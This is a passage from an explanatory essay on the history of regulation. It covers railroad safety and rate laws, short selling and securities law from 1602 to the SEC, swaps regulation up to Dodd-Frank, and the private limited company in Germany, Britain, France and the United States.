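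States began to require automatic couplers in the 1880s. McChord, a member of the Interstate Commerce Commission, argued in a 1913 speech, *Prevention of Railroad Accidents*, that this made matters worse because different states' laws led railroads to adopt different designs. But the conflicting laws changed the companies' interests. The railroads had long resisted regulation, but in 1893 their trade association backed a single federal standard, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2022).

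The Safety Appliance Act of March 2, 1893, gave railroads until January 1, 1898, to fit automatic couplers to cars in interstate traffic and power brakes to enough cars for the engineer to control the train. Employers could no longer plead assumption of risk against a worker hurt by an illegal car. The Interstate Commerce Commission extended the deadline twice, to August 1, 1900. It appointed its first equipment inspector only in 1899 and had 31 by 1913. The requirement of a "sufficient" number of braked cars proved too vague to enforce, so Congress set a minimum of 50 percent in 1903, and the commission later raised it to 85 percent.

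McChord reported that coupling accidents killed 433 employees in 1893 and 209 in 1911, when there were almost twice as many cars and locomotives. Deaths per million cars and locomotives fell from 333 to 87. McDonald's yearly figures, which cover only trainmen, show how the change came about.

| Year | Trainmen | Killed coupling cars | Injured coupling cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 179,636 | 310 | 8,753 |
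| 1894 | 160,033 | 181 | 5,539 |
| 1899 | 178,851 | 180 | 5,055 |
| 1901 | 209,043 | 163 | 2,377 |
| 1907 | 317,808 | 272 | 4,062 |
| 1908 | 281,645 | 198 | 3,116 |

The biggest fall in deaths came in the first year, long before the deadline and during a depression that cut traffic and jobs, so the act cannot explain all of it. Injuries are better evidence of the act's effect because they fell by more than half between 1899 and 1901, just as the deadline passed, while the number of trainmen grew. Deaths later rose again, but more people were working and railroads were probably reporting accidents more fully.

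Congress did not follow Britain in requiring the block system. The commission recommended a federal requirement in 1903, and members introduced a bill in every session from 1905, but none had passed when McChord spoke in 1913. Railroads extended block signals on their own, from about 48,700 miles in 1906 to 76,400 in 1911. In 1911, 10,485 people died in train movements in the United States and 855 in the United Kingdom, according to Hansard (1914). In 1900, American trains had covered only about twice as many miles as British trains, so heavier traffic explains a small part of the gap.

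### Whom the rules protected

In 1965 the historian Gabriel Kolko argued that railroad leaders had wanted federal regulation all along. Their private agreements to keep prices up kept collapsing because members cheated, and under a law requiring every company to publish its rates and charge them, the government would enforce those rates. The Elkins Act of 1903 fits this account, since it punished secret discounts and railroad lawyers helped draft it. The act of 1887 is harder to reconcile with Kolko's account, because it banned the traffic-sharing agreements that the railroads relied on, and they then spent a decade fighting the commission in court. They also opposed the Hepburn Act.

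The political scientist Elizabeth Sanders gives more weight to organized farmers, which seems more accurate on prices. But farmers were also only part of the public. The commission mostly acted on complaints from shippers, who had the records and the incentive to complain, and a shipper who won a lower rate did not have to pass the savings on to customers.

Safety rules came first where they cost the companies least or where the victims were most respectable. Automatic couplers and power brakes made longer, heavier trains possible, and McChord thought they had repaid the railroads handsomely. In Britain, passengers were protected by the act of 1889, but workers, who made up nearly half the dead in 1887, did not get rules on equipment until 1900. In the United States, more than half of the 163,171 people who died on the railroads between 1890 and 1909 were trespassers, mostly people walking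 on the tracks, and no federal safety law dealt with them.

### The dates

The table dates safety rules and price rules separately.

| Clock | Safety, Britain | Safety, United States | Prices, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use | 1830 | 1830 | 1830 |
| Wide use | about 1850 | about 1850 | about 1870 |
| Visible disaster | 1841, Sonning | 1853, Norwalk | early 1870s, farmers' protests |
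| First response | 1839, level crossings | 1841, *Murray* | 1871, Illinois |
| General statute | 1840, inspectors | 1893, couplers and brakes | 1887, Interstate Commerce Act |
| Working enforcement | 1842, new lines; 1890s, old lines | 1900 | 1906 |
| Settled rule | 1889 | 1900 | 1906 |
| **Years to general statute** | | | |
| from first use | 10 | 63 | 57 |
| from wide use | law came first | 43 | 17 |
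| from disaster | law came first | 40 | about 15 |
| **Years from first use to working enforcement** | 12, or over 60 on old lines | 70 | 76 |

The entry for high prices marks the point when complaints became a political movement, because they did not produce a single disaster. British prices are missing because Parliament capped many charges in the companies' own acts from the beginning, and in 1854 it banned unfair preference between customers. The settled dates are fairly secure. The *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* still applies in part in Northern Ireland, and federal control of maximum rates lasted until Congress loosened it in 1980.

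The British safety column is the easiest to misread. Parliament passed a general railway statute in 1840, after ten years, but it gave nobody the power to make an existing line safer. Parliament made the block system, interlocking and automatic brakes compulsory in 1889, eleven weeks after the Armagh accident. By then the block system had been available for about 39 years, interlocking for 33 and the automatic brake for at least 12.

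## Securities markets and swaps, 1602 to 2010

The Dutch East India Company offered its shares to the public in 1602, and only eight years later the Dutch States General banned one way of trading them. Traders ignored the ban for the rest of the century. Britain and the United States also legislated early against practices they disliked, but took far longer to set up a public body that could enforce rules on selling shares. The United States repeated much of this history after 1981 with swaps, a new kind of contract.

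### Short selling in Amsterdam

In Amsterdam alone, 1,143 people subscribed for shares in 1602, according to *The world's first stock exchange* (Petram, 2011). A shareholder who wanted to sell went with the buyer to the company's offices, where a bookkeeper transferred the share between their accounts once two directors had approved. By 1607 some traders were using forward contracts instead, as Amsterdam's grain merchants had done for decades. In a forward contract, two people agree on the price of a sale that will take place months later. Neither pays anything at the start, and the seller does not need to own the share until delivery.

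Short sellers sell a share first and buy it later, so they make money if the price falls. Kent Clark Center's *Shorting-selling is as Old as Financial Markets* recounts that Isaac le Maire, a merchant who had helped found the company, agreed in his first short-sale contract to deliver shares in a year's time at 145 guilders for each 100 guilders of their original value. If the price had fallen to 125 by the delivery date, the seller could have bought a share with an original value of 3,000 guilders for 3,750, delivered it for 4,350 and kept 600. If the price had risen to 230, where it stood in early 1611, the seller would have lost 2,550 guilders on the same share.

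Le Maire had resigned as a director in 1605 after a dispute over his expenses. In 1609 he and nine partners sold far more shares forward than they owned. The directors complained to the provincial government that the partners were spreading bad rumors and selling a few shares cheaply to drive the price down. They said this would harm widows and orphans who had to sell in a hurry. Other shareholders petitioned against a ban. They said the price was low because the directors spent too much on warfare, and warned that if traders had to register every contract, the directors could use the information in their own dealing. Petram adds that without short selling, people who think a share is overpriced can only stay out of the market, so the price may reflect only the views of optimists.

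The States General sided with the directors on February 27, 1610. Traders had to register each forward contract in the company's books within a month, or the buyer could have it declared void. Before the ban could stop Le Maire's syndicate, the company paid its first dividend, in mace, that April. The share price rose, and the partners lost about 45,000 guilders.

### Promises that courts would not enforce

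Traders went on selling short and added a clause to their contracts renouncing the ban. The authorities reissued the ban several times from 1621. Judges generally enforced forward contracts, but released any buyer who could prove that the seller had not owned the share.

In effect, the ban let buyers get out of a bad deal for free. Sebastiaen da Cunha bought shares forward from nine sellers before war with England brought the price down from about 490 to 315 in 1665. Petram estimates that Da Cunha stood to lose up to 50,000 guilders. He went to court, where the sellers did not appear, and in 1667 the judges declared his contracts void.

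If every buyer had done this, nobody would have sold short again. But in the records of the provincial court, Petram found only two buyers who escaped their losses this way. Most paid because they wanted to keep trading. From the 1660s many dealt in clubs that met regularly and could expel members who broke their word. This worked until the losses exceeded the value of a buyer's reputation. When the price halved between July 1671 and the summer of 1672, several buyers refused to pay, and one said he had bought nothing but "air". Traders usually balanced their purchases with sales to other people, so one refusal could expose a chain of them to losses.

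In *The Past and Future of Exchanges as Regulators*, Stringham (2016) cites Amsterdam as evidence that stock markets can govern themselves. Petram agrees that reputation allowed short selling to continue, but argues that the trading clubs could not have developed without the courts. Judges had already ruled, for example, that a good-faith buyer could keep a share even if an earlier owner had lost it through fraud. Petram's account is more convincing because it also explains why the clubs' discipline broke down in 1672.

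### Time bargains in London

London's share market grew up in the 1690s, and Parliament soon tried to control its brokers with the *Brokers Act 1696*, which took effect on May 1, 1697. In the preamble, Parliament accused brokers of conspiring to move prices for their own profit. Under the Act, brokers needed a license from the Lord Mayor and aldermen, who could admit no more than a hundred. They had to carry a silver medal engraved with their name and record every contract within three days, and they could not trade for themselves. Anyone who dealt in bank stock or public debt without a license faced a £500 fine and three mornings in the pillory.

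The act also voided all options except those that ran for three days or less. An option is a contract in which one side pays a premium for the right to buy or sell later at a fixed price, or to walk away. The act was due to expire after about three years, but the *Exportation (No. 2) Act 1698* extended it.

Memories of the South Sea speculation helped to produce a harsher law, the *Stock Jobbing Act 1733*, which took effect on June 1, 1734. It is usually called Barnard's Act, after the London merchant and member of Parliament Sir John Barnard. The act voided all options and bets on the price of securities, and let anyone who had paid a premium sue to recover it, with double costs. It also penalized selling stock one did not own, as Le Maire had done. The British called sales for future delivery "time bargains".

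The act achieved very little. According to Hansard, courts held that it covered English government debt but not foreign debt. Hansard also records a member's account of 200 actions brought against traders around the end of the eighteenth century, which all failed because a broker refused to testify in the first. Adam Smith observed in the 1760s that the courts would not enforce time bargains, but that traders paid large losses punctually because nobody would deal with a defaulter, known as a "lame duck".

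New York followed the same path more quickly. In April 1792, weeks after a speculator's failure set off a panic, the state made sales of stock the seller did not own unenforceable. It repealed the rule in 1858.

### How exchanges made their own rules

London's traders at first relied on gossip to identify bad payers, and then on membership. In 1762, 150 brokers rented Jonathan's Coffee House for their own use, but an excluded broker sued and won. The brokers bought a building in 1773 and named it the Stock Exchange. Initially anyone could enter by paying a daily fee, but the exchange later restricted entry to members, who had to reapply each year.

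According to Stringham, the exchange's first printed rulebook, from 1812, required two members who knew an applicant's circumstances to recommend him. Members took disputes to arbitrators, and to the exchange's committee if arbitration failed. A member who did not pay his debts lost his membership at once, and the other members had to report him. Any money he was still owed on other trades went to his creditors in equal shares, so he could not collect on his profitable trades while defaulting on his losing ones. He could apply to return after showing the committee his accounts, but if he had behaved dishonorably, his name went up on a blackboard.

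These rules made Barnard's Act largely irrelevant, and in 1860 the Chancellor of the Exchequer, William Gladstone, proposed to repeal it. He wanted a penny stamp tax on brokers' contracts, and the Stock Exchange asked for the repeal in return. One minister told the House of Commons that the act's main remaining effect was "to arm dishonest persons with the means of repudiating inconvenient contracts", as Hansard records. Opponents replied that the government was selling public morality for a tax. William Bovill, a lawyer, objected more persuasively that brokers would not have paid to remove the act unless they had found it a real obstacle.

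The Commons backed repeal by 181 votes to 58 at the bill's second reading, according to Hansard. The Solicitor General had assured members that a gambling act of 1845 would still void a contract if both sides intended to pay only the difference in price and not deliver the shares. From 1860, a trader could lawfully sell stock he did not yet own, as long as the sale was genuine. The same distinction between a sale and a bet troubled American lawmakers when swaps appeared.

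*The evolution of the structure and performance of the London Stock Exchange* (Neal and Davis, 2006) reports that by 1914 the exchange listed a third of the public capital available to investors worldwide, and that its owners left its members to govern it. The New York Stock Exchange, which began with an agreement among 24 brokers in 1792, also governed itself. By 1865 it required companies seeking a place on its main list to submit a statement of their capital and resources, and it later demanded regular reports.

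Exchange rules protected members from one another much better than they protected the public. *Regulating IPOs* (Burhop, Chambers and Cheffins, 2014) compared new companies that came to the London market between 1900 and 1913 through an "Official Quotation", which imposed the exchange's stricter conditions, with those that used the lighter "Special Settlement" route. Companies that took the lighter route failed considerably more often, even after controlling for differences between firms, and their investors earned extremely poor returns. An earlier version (Chambers, Burhop and Cheffins, 2011) also covered Berlin, where the law was tougher, and found that London companies with an Official Quotation failed almost as rarely as Berlin's. The exchange could screen companies about as well as a state when it chose to, but it also let in many that it had barely screened.

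### Prospectuses and "blue sky"

Lawmakers eventually found that requiring sellers of new shares to say what they were selling was more useful than banning trades. *The Public Offer of Securities in the United Kingdom* (Gleeson and Bloomenthal, 1999) traces the British rules on prospectuses, the documents that invite the public to buy shares in a company, to the companies act of 1844, the first to require a disclosure document with an issue of shares. Parliament dropped the requirement within a few years and then rebuilt it piece by piece.

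A tramway company in Plymouth told investors that it had the right to use steam power, but it still needed the Board of Trade's consent, which the Board mostly refused. In *Derry v. Peek* (1889) the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the directors were not liable for fraud because they had honestly believed the statement. Parliament responded in 1890 by making directors liable for false statements in a prospectus unless they had reasonable grounds to believe them.

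Parliament's *Companies Act 1900* required people named as directors in a prospectus to have filed their written consent first, so a promoter could no longer use a famous name without permission. It also listed what a prospectus must include. The *Companies Act 1907* extended disclosure to companies that did not invite the public to subscribe, by requiring them to file a statement in lieu of a prospectus before issuing shares.

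*The Dawn of Regulation* (2016) notes that no British statute regulated share trading in August 1914, and that by early 1946 an act of 1939 allowed only registered dealers to trade shares with the public. The London Stock Exchange opposed public regulation in 1914 but was lobbying for the new scheme by 1944.

Kansas went further than requiring disclosure. Its bank commissioner, Joseph Dolley, complained that salesmen were cheating farmers with shares in worthless mines and oil wells, which people called pieces of "blue sky". Under the state's "blue sky" law of March 1911, a company needed the commissioner's permission to sell securities, and he could refuse if he thought its plans unfair or unlikely to give investors a fair return. Dolley said he had examined about 1,500 companies and approved fewer than 100. The Supreme Court upheld laws of this kind in 1917, and by 1933 every state except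 Nevada had one.

Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller argued in *Origin of the Blue Sky Laws* (1991) that small banks supported the laws because savers who could not buy shares would leave their money on deposit. That may explain why Kansas wanted such a strict law, and it casts doubt on Dolley's figures. An approval rate under 7 percent must have kept out some honest companies. The laws were also easy to avoid, because a state could not readily stop a firm elsewhere from selling by mail, and many states exempted shares listed on large exchanges.

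### The acts of 1933 and 1934

The Dow Jones average of leading American shares peaked at 381 on September 3, 1929, and fell by almost a quarter over October 28 and 29. By July 1932 it stood at 41. A congressional report estimated that half of the $50 billion of securities sold in the United States since the First World War had proved worthless. In early 1933 a Senate inquiry led by its counsel, Ferdinand Pecora, showed that leading banks had sold securities to the public while hiding what they knew about them.

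The Securities Act of May 27, 1933, required a company issuing new securities to file a registration statement that disclosed its accounts, the pay of its senior managers, the names of its large shareholders, the underwriters' commission and what the money was for. Buyers got the main facts in a prospectus. If the statement contained a serious falsehood, buyers could sue the company, its directors, its underwriters and the accountants who had certified the figures.

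Gleeson and Bloomenthal say that the American prospectus was modeled on the British one and that its list of contents also drew on the New York Stock Exchange's requirements. The American law added a waiting period between filing and sale, during which officials could review the statement and issue a stop order if it was deficient. The Federal Trade Commission did this work for the first year. Unlike the Kansas commissioner, it could not block a company for being a bad investment if the company had disclosed the facts that made it one.

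The Securities Exchange Act of June 6, 1934, dealt with shares already on the market. It required listed companies to publish regular reports and exchanges to register, and it let the Federal Reserve limit how much investors borrowed to buy shares. It also created the five-member Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to enforce both this act and the Securities Act of 1933. Congress left the regulation of short selling to the SEC. In 1938 the SEC allowed short sales only at a price higher than the most recent different price, to prevent short sellers from repeatedly pushing down a falling share price.

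The exchanges kept their own rules under the SEC's supervision. A scandal in 1938 helped the SEC take charge. The New York Stock Exchange discovered that Richard Whitney, a former president who had led its campaign against the 1934 act, had been stealing from customers and from a fund for the families of dead members. He went to prison, and the exchange replaced its old leadership with a salaried president.

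### Did disclosure help investors?

The economist George Stigler tested whether the 1933 act had helped investors in *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets* (1964). He compared large new share issues by industrial companies from 1923 to 1928 with those from 1949 to 1955, measuring each against the market as a whole for five years. In both periods, the new issues trailed the market by about a fifth after one year. The later issues did significantly better than the earlier ones only in the third and fourth years, and Stigler concluded that the SEC had done little for investors.

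Irwin Friend and Edward Herman replied the same year that Stigler's data contained errors and that the later issues had generally done better. They also gave more weight to his finding that the gap between the best and worst issues was much wider in the 1920s than later. The narrower gap could mean that the law had kept out only frauds, or that it had also kept out risky but promising firms, and Stigler's data cannot distinguish the two. Carol Simon got further in 1989 by dividing the issues into groups. She found that shares of established companies on the New York Stock Exchange were fairly priced before and after the act, while shares of new companies sold elsewhere were badly overpriced only before it.

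George Benston examined the 1934 act in a 1973 article. About 60 percent of companies on the New York Stock Exchange had published their sales figures before the law required it, so he compared their shares with those of the companies that had not. He found that the new rule made no measurable difference to returns or risk. But sales were a small part of what the law required, and most of the companies that had not published them already published their profits. The comparison would also miss any benefit that reached all shares alike, such as greater confidence in the market.

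The legal scholar Paul Mahoney questioned both the case for the acts and their results. In 2005 he and two colleagues examined 55 of the "stock pools", groups of traders whom the Senate had accused of pushing up prices and selling to the public. The shares the pools traded rose modestly in price and did not collapse when the pools stopped. In a 2001 article on the politics of the 1933 act, Mahoney argued that its waiting period protected old investment banks from aggressive newcomers.

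The best evidence for compulsory disclosure comes from 1964, when Congress extended the reporting rules to large companies whose shares traded outside the exchanges. In a 2006 study, Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen compared these companies with similar listed ones. Shares of the companies most affected outperformed those of the listed companies by 11.5 to 22.1 percent between the first proposal and the date the rules took effect. Together, these studies suggest that compulsory disclosure did little for buyers of well-known shares but helped buyers of obscure ones considerably.

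### Swaps

A swap is an agreement to exchange payments. In 1981 IBM owed money in Swiss francs and German marks and wanted to owe dollars. The World Bank wanted to borrow francs and marks, which carried lower interest rates, but had already borrowed heavily in Switzerland. The investment bank Salomon Brothers arranged for the World Bank to borrow dollars and for each side to cover the other's payments. Other firms had tried similar deals, but this one made swaps famous.

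Most later swaps concerned interest rates. Suppose a company owes $10 million at a rate that changes every year. It agrees to pay a bank a fixed 5 percent a year on $10 million and to receive the changing rate in return. If the rate rises to 7 percent, the bank pays the company $200,000, which covers the extra interest on its loan. If it falls to 3 percent, the company pays the bank $200,000. Neither side hands over the $10 million, which is called the notional amount. A company with no loan could sign the same contract as a bet on interest rates.

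Like the time bargains of the eighteenth century, swaps were settled by paying differences. It was uncertain whether American courts would enforce them, because federal law made futures contracts, which are standardized forwards, illegal outside regulated exchanges, and old state laws made bets on prices void. The London borough of Hammersmith and Fulham lost heavily on swaps when interest rates rose, and in 1991 the House of Lords ruled that councils had no power to make them. The banks therefore could not enforce the contracts, just as Da Cunha's sellers could not enforce theirs in 1667.

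Swap dealers wrote their own rules, as London's brokers had. They formed an association in 1985 and drew up a standard contract that set out what happens if one side fails. In 1992 Congress let the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, exempt swaps, and the CFTC did so in January 1993. In 1994 Procter & Gamble lost $157 million on swaps it had bought from Bankers Trust. Members of Congress introduced bills to regulate the market, but none passed.

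On May 7, 1998, the CFTC, under Brooksley Born, published a list of questions about whether swaps needed more regulation. The Treasury Secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the SEC objected the same day. They feared that even asking would cast doubt on whether trillions of dollars of existing contracts were legal. That September the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which held swaps and similar contracts with a face value of more than $1 trillion, nearly failed, and fourteen financial firms put in $3.6 billion to save it. Congress nevertheless barred the CFTC from making new rules for six months, and Born left in 1999.

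The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of December 21, 2000, exempted most swaps between large or wealthy parties from federal regulation and overrode state gambling laws. Lynn Stout, a law professor, later argued that the act had removed an old and useful limit on betting, because traders who could not sue to enforce a bet had dealt only with people they trusted. The notional amount of privately traded derivatives, mostly swaps, grew from about $95 trillion at the end of 2000 to about $670 trillion in mid-2008. These totals exaggerate the money at risk, as the example of the $10 million loan shows, and the market had also grown quickly before 2000.

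The worst losses came from credit default swaps, in which the buyer pays a regular premium and the seller pays out if a named borrower defaults. A swap works like insurance, but the buyer does not have to own the debt, and the seller did not have to hold reserves as an insurer would. A subsidiary of the insurance group AIG had sold this protection on about $78 billion of securities backed largely by mortgages. As the prices of those securities fell, AIG's customers could demand cash collateral, and AIG ran out of cash. The Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion on September 16, 2008, and the government's commitments eventually reached $182 billion.

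Other swaps came through the crisis much better. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed that September, sellers of protection on its debt had contracts covering about $72 billion, but after offsetting claims only about $5 billion changed hands. Lehman also had interest rate swaps of about $9 trillion at a London clearing house, a body that stands between buyer and seller and collects a deposit, or margin, from both. The clearing house closed these out within weeks, and Lehman's margin covered the losses. The exemption of 2000 was therefore most harmful where a seller could promise to cover huge losses without setting aside money to pay them. Regulation might not have prevented that harm, since AIG already had a federal supervisor that missed the danger.

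The Dodd-Frank Act of July 21, 2010, largely reversed the exemption. It required dealers to register and hold capital, traders to report every swap to a central database, and standard swaps to go through clearing houses. The CFTC supervises most swaps and began to require clearing in March 2013. The SEC supervises swaps on single companies' securities, and dealers in those swaps did not have to register until late 2021.

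### The dates

| Clock | Shares, Dutch Republic | Shares, Britain | Shares, United States | Swaps, United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First use | 1602 | 1657 | about 1790 | 1981 |
| Wide use | 1609 | 1695 | 1920s | about 1990 |
| Visible disaster | 1609, Le Maire's syndicate | 1720, South Sea crash | 1929, crash | 2008, AIG |
| First response | 1610, ban | 1697, brokers | 1792, New York ban | 1992, power to exempt |
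| General statute | none by 1700 | 1844, prospectuses | 1911, Kansas | 2010, Dodd-Frank |
| Working enforcement | none by 1700 | by 1946, registered dealers | 1934, SEC | 2013, clearing |
| Settled rule | none by 1700 | 1900, prospectuses | 1934 | too early to say |
| **Years to first response** | | | | |
| from first use | 8 | 40 | about 2 | 11 |
| **Years to general statute** | | | | |
| from first use | | 187 | about 120 | 29 |
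| from wide use | | 149 | law came first | about 20 |
| from disaster | | 124 | law came first | 2 |
| **Years from first use to working enforcement** | | about 290 | about 145 | 32 |

The Dutch date for wide use comes from Gelderblom and Jonker's *Completing a Financial Revolution*, which found that by 1609 the share market was strong enough to dictate the terms of new public debt. The British column starts in 1657, when the English East India Company's capital became permanent. The Stock Exchange's rulebook of 1812 is not counted as working enforcement because it bound only members. Counting it would shorten the British time to enforcement by about 130 years. The American column uses the Kansas law as the general statute, though the federal act of 1933, passed four years after the crash, would be a better choice for investors who bought by mail.

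The swaps column depends most on the choice of disaster. Congress regulated swaps in 2010, 16 years after Procter & Gamble's losses in 1994 and 12 years after the near-collapse of Long-Term Capital Management in 1998. The act of 2000 also covered the whole activity, so a strict reader could call it the general statute and put the lag at 19 years, counting from 1981, although its purpose was to keep regulators out.

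## The private limited company in four countries, 1892 to 1997

By the early 1870s, businesses in Britain, France, Germany and most American states could form a corporation simply by registering. The corporation suited railways and banks better than a workshop with two owners. Germany created a separate form for small firms in 1892, Britain in 1907 and France in 1925, but American firms got a workable version only in the 1980s and 1990s. *Putting the Corporation in its Place* (Guinnane, Harris and colleagues, 2007) compares the four countries. All of them had strong economies and many small firms, so the comparison comes close to a natural experiment on the timing of a law.

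### The choice between two bad forms

Suppose two engineers start a machine shop. One puts in $51,000 and the other $49,000, and they spend it all on machines built for their products. The machines would sell for $30,000 at auction.

If they form a partnership, each is liable for all of its debts, and either can leave at almost any time. If one leaves, the partnership ends, and the other must buy out that partner's stake or sell the machines at a loss of $70,000. Even a threat to leave gives a partner strong leverage in an argument. Guinnane and colleagues call this risk untimely dissolution.

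If two people form a corporation to run a shop, neither can withdraw the money they invested, but the owner with 51 percent can elect the directors. If the shop earns $20,000 a year, that owner can take it all as salary and pay no dividend. The other owner cannot force the firm to close and will struggle to sell their shares, a situation called minority oppression.

In a private limited company, all the owners have limited liability, the shares do not trade publicly, and the founders can write most of the internal rules themselves. The engineers could require a three-quarters vote to close the firm, so that neither could break it up alone, and could require both owners to consent to any salary. These rules could leave them deadlocked if they fall out. Founders who worry more about a walkout than about a domineering majority can write different rules.

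### Germany: a form invented by statute

Germany introduced general incorporation in 1870, and a stock market bubble soon followed. Of the 1,005 corporations formed between 1867 and 1873, 160 were in liquidation or bankruptcy by September 1874. In 1884 the Reichstag, the German parliament, passed rules to protect investors. It raised the minimum face value of a share tenfold to 1,000 marks, required founders to find buyers for every share before the company could operate, and required fuller accounts. These rules made incorporation unattractive to smaller firms, which did not sell shares to the public.

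In 1888 the German government asked the chambers of commerce whether businesses needed another legal form, and most of those that gave an opinion said yes. The Reichstag created the *Gesellschaft mit beschränkter Haftung* ("company with limited liability"), or GmbH, in 1892. A GmbH needed capital of at least 20,000 marks, more than forty times the country's annual output per person. Each sale of a share required a notary, which kept the shares off the stock exchange. Unless the owners agreed on other rules, closing the firm took the votes of three-quarters of the capital, and a simple majority decided most other matters. The owners could not give up their right to dismiss the manager.

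Many lawyers disliked the GmbH. They divided businesses into associations of people, such as partnerships, and associations of capital, such as corporations, and the GmbH had features of both. Some also thought that commercial law should codify what merchants already did, not create new institutions. On that view, law should lag behind practice.

Firms took up the GmbH slowly at first. It accounted for about a third of new multi-owner firms in Prussia, the largest German state, by 1912 and about half by 1932. Between 1892 and 1932, the share of ordinary partnerships fell from nearly 90 percent to less than 40 percent, while the number of new corporations hardly changed. The high minimum capital probably held the GmbH back, since a third of Prussia's GmbHs in 1913 had exactly the minimum of 20,000 marks.

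### Britain: practice before statute

Britain's act of 1862 required a company to have seven shareholders but did not require them to be independent investors, so the owner of a small business could keep nearly all the shares and give one each to six relatives or employees. Harris (2009) found in *The Private Origins of the Private Company* that such companies spread for at least three decades before Parliament recognized them. The proportion of new companies with a nominal capital below £10,000 rose from 34 percent in 1877 to 57 percent in 1906.

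The practice reached the House of Lords in *Salomon v. Salomon* (1897). Aron Salomon, a London boot manufacturer, had sold his business to a company in return for shares and a debenture, a type of secured loan. The company's seven shareholders were Salomon, his wife and five of their children. After the company failed, the Lords held that it was a separate person from Salomon, so he could collect on his loan before the unsecured creditors. A government committee had already described such arrangements as a way "to escape the operation of the bankruptcy law", though it recommended only that companies disclose them.

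Parliament then made the same mistake as Germany. Its Companies Act of 1900 was meant to protect public investors, but it also raised costs for companies that never sought any. New registrations fell from 4,849 in 1900 to 3,343 in 1901, although Harris notes that the Boer War and a weak economy contributed. The Companies Act of 1907 therefore exempted private companies from the stricter disclosure rules. To qualify, a company had to restrict the transfer of its shares, have no more than fifty shareholders and not invite the public to invest. It needed only two members, so a sole trader had to recruit one other member instead of six.

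Between 1922 and 1926, 93 percent of new companies were private. Much of this was relabeling, because firms that had long been private in practice now had their own legal category. But the share of new companies with a capital of £5,000 or less also rose, from 35 percent in 1901 to 76 percent in 1936.

In 1907 Parliament introduced another form for small firms, the limited partnership, in which some partners have limited liability but may not manage the business. It attracted 144 firms in its first year and about 50 a year over the next decade. Guinnane and colleagues suggest that the courts' long hostility to such partnerships put businesses off, while the private company benefited from half a century of decisions on company law.

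### France: a form inherited from Germany

France recovered Alsace and Lorraine from Germany after the First World War, along with at least 400 GmbHs. Their owners did not want to convert them into French partnerships or corporations, so they pressed the French government to legalize the form. In 1919 a near-translation of the German statute reached the National Assembly as a bill, but opponents objected to copying the defeated enemy, and its sponsors withdrew it. Chambers of commerce across France then campaigned for the form, and parliament passed a different version on March 7, 1925, without a dissenting vote.

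The French *société à responsabilité limitée* (SARL) needed capital of 25,000 francs, less than five times income per person. Owners of a quarter of the shares could block any sale of shares. Founders could name a manager in the articles, whom the other owners could then remove only through a court. This left minority owners more exposed than the German rules did, but it appealed to managers who owned only a small part of the firm.

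SARLs soon accounted for the vast majority of new firms. The number of new partnerships fell by as much as 90 percent by the mid-1930s, and limited partnerships almost disappeared. France was the slowest of the three European countries to legislate, yet its firms switched fastest, probably in part because so many of them could meet the lower capital requirement.

### The United States: an early start that failed

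Pennsylvania created a similar form in 1874, 18 years before Germany. Its "partnership association" let three or more people in any lawful business limit their liability by filing a statement with a county official. Michigan, New Jersey and Ohio copied it within seven years, and Virginia passed a similar law. The steelmaker Andrew Carnegie used the form for a time, but few others did.

Judges made the partnership association risky to use. In *Maloney v. Bruce* (1880), the Pennsylvania court held a firm's members liable for all its debts because the firm's statement was too vague. It had listed "furniture, fixtures and all the goods, tools and chattels" in one building at a single value of $12,500. The court would have forgiven a similar defect in a corporation. In 1897 a Massachusetts court treated a Pennsylvania association as an ordinary partnership, so members who did business across state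 lines could not rely on limited liability.

Lawyers were also reluctant to recommend a form that courts had rarely interpreted, and courts had little to interpret because so few firms used it. New Jersey had only about five cases in a century.

*Revisiting American Exceptionalism* (Lamoreaux 2013) traces the strictness of American business law to politics. Most white men in the United States could vote before the states passed general incorporation laws. Many voters resented the privileges of chartered companies, so legislatures limited what corporations could do, and elites relied on the courts to protect property and creditors. In Britain and on the Continent, general incorporation came before mass suffrage, and the laws were looser. This explanation works well for the nineteenth century but less well after the 1930s, by which time permissive incorporation laws had spread across the United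 States.

American firms also had less reason to ask for a new form, because incorporation was becoming cheaper in the United States while Germany and Britain were making it more expensive. Just before the First World War, the United States had about 250,000 corporations, or 2.5 for every thousand people, against fewer than 0.1 per thousand in Germany. But partnerships still made up more than 60 percent of multi-owner firms in 1947, so the corporation evidently did not suit many owners. As late as the 1950s, American courts were likely to strike down an agreement that gave minority shareholders a veto. North Carolina permitted such agreements in 1955, and about a dozen states followed over the next thirty years.

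### An oil company, a tax test and fifty states

Taxes explain much of the remaining delay. A corporation pays tax on its profits, and its shareholders pay tax again on their dividends. A partnership pays no income tax, and its partners report its profits or losses on their own returns. From the Second World War until the 1980s, the top personal rates were so high that a profitable firm could often save tax by incorporating and reinvesting its profits. Demand for limited liability with partnership taxation came mainly from ventures that expected early losses, which their investors could deduct from other income.

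Hamilton Brothers, an oil explorer based in Denver, was one of these. It had been using Panamanian companies that combined limited liability with partnership taxation, but Panama limited their capital, and American courts might not have respected the liability shield. According to Hamill (1998), *The Origins Behind the Limited Liability Company*, the firm's advisers drafted an American version, the limited liability company (LLC), and took it to Alaska in 1975 and 1976. Kleedehn (1976), in *CS Senate Bill #354, Limited Liability Company Act*, predicted that the filing fees would earn Alaska more than $1 million a year, but the bill failed. The advisers then took it to Wyoming, which enacted it on March 4, 1977.

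The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, had to decide how to tax the LLC. Its 1960 rules taxed an unincorporated firm as a corporation if it had at least three of four typical corporate features. In 1980 the IRS ruled privately that Wyoming's LLC would not be taxed as a corporation under these rules, but it also proposed to tax every firm with limited liability as one. It dropped the proposal in 1983 and promised to study the question. Fewer than a hundred firms became LLCs in the first decade of Wyoming's law, and only Florida copied it.

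The IRS finally settled the matter on September 2, 1988, in *Rev. Rul. 88-76*, which concerned a Wyoming real estate company with 25 members, three of them managers.

| Corporate feature | Did the company have it? |
|---|---|
| Limited liability | Yes. No member or manager was liable for its debts. |
| Centralized management | Yes. Three members ran it for the rest. |
| Continuity of life | No. If a member died, retired or went bankrupt, it dissolved unless all the others agreed to continue. |
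| Free transfer of interests | No. A buyer could receive profits but could not become a member without everyone's consent. |

With two features out of four, the company counted as a partnership.

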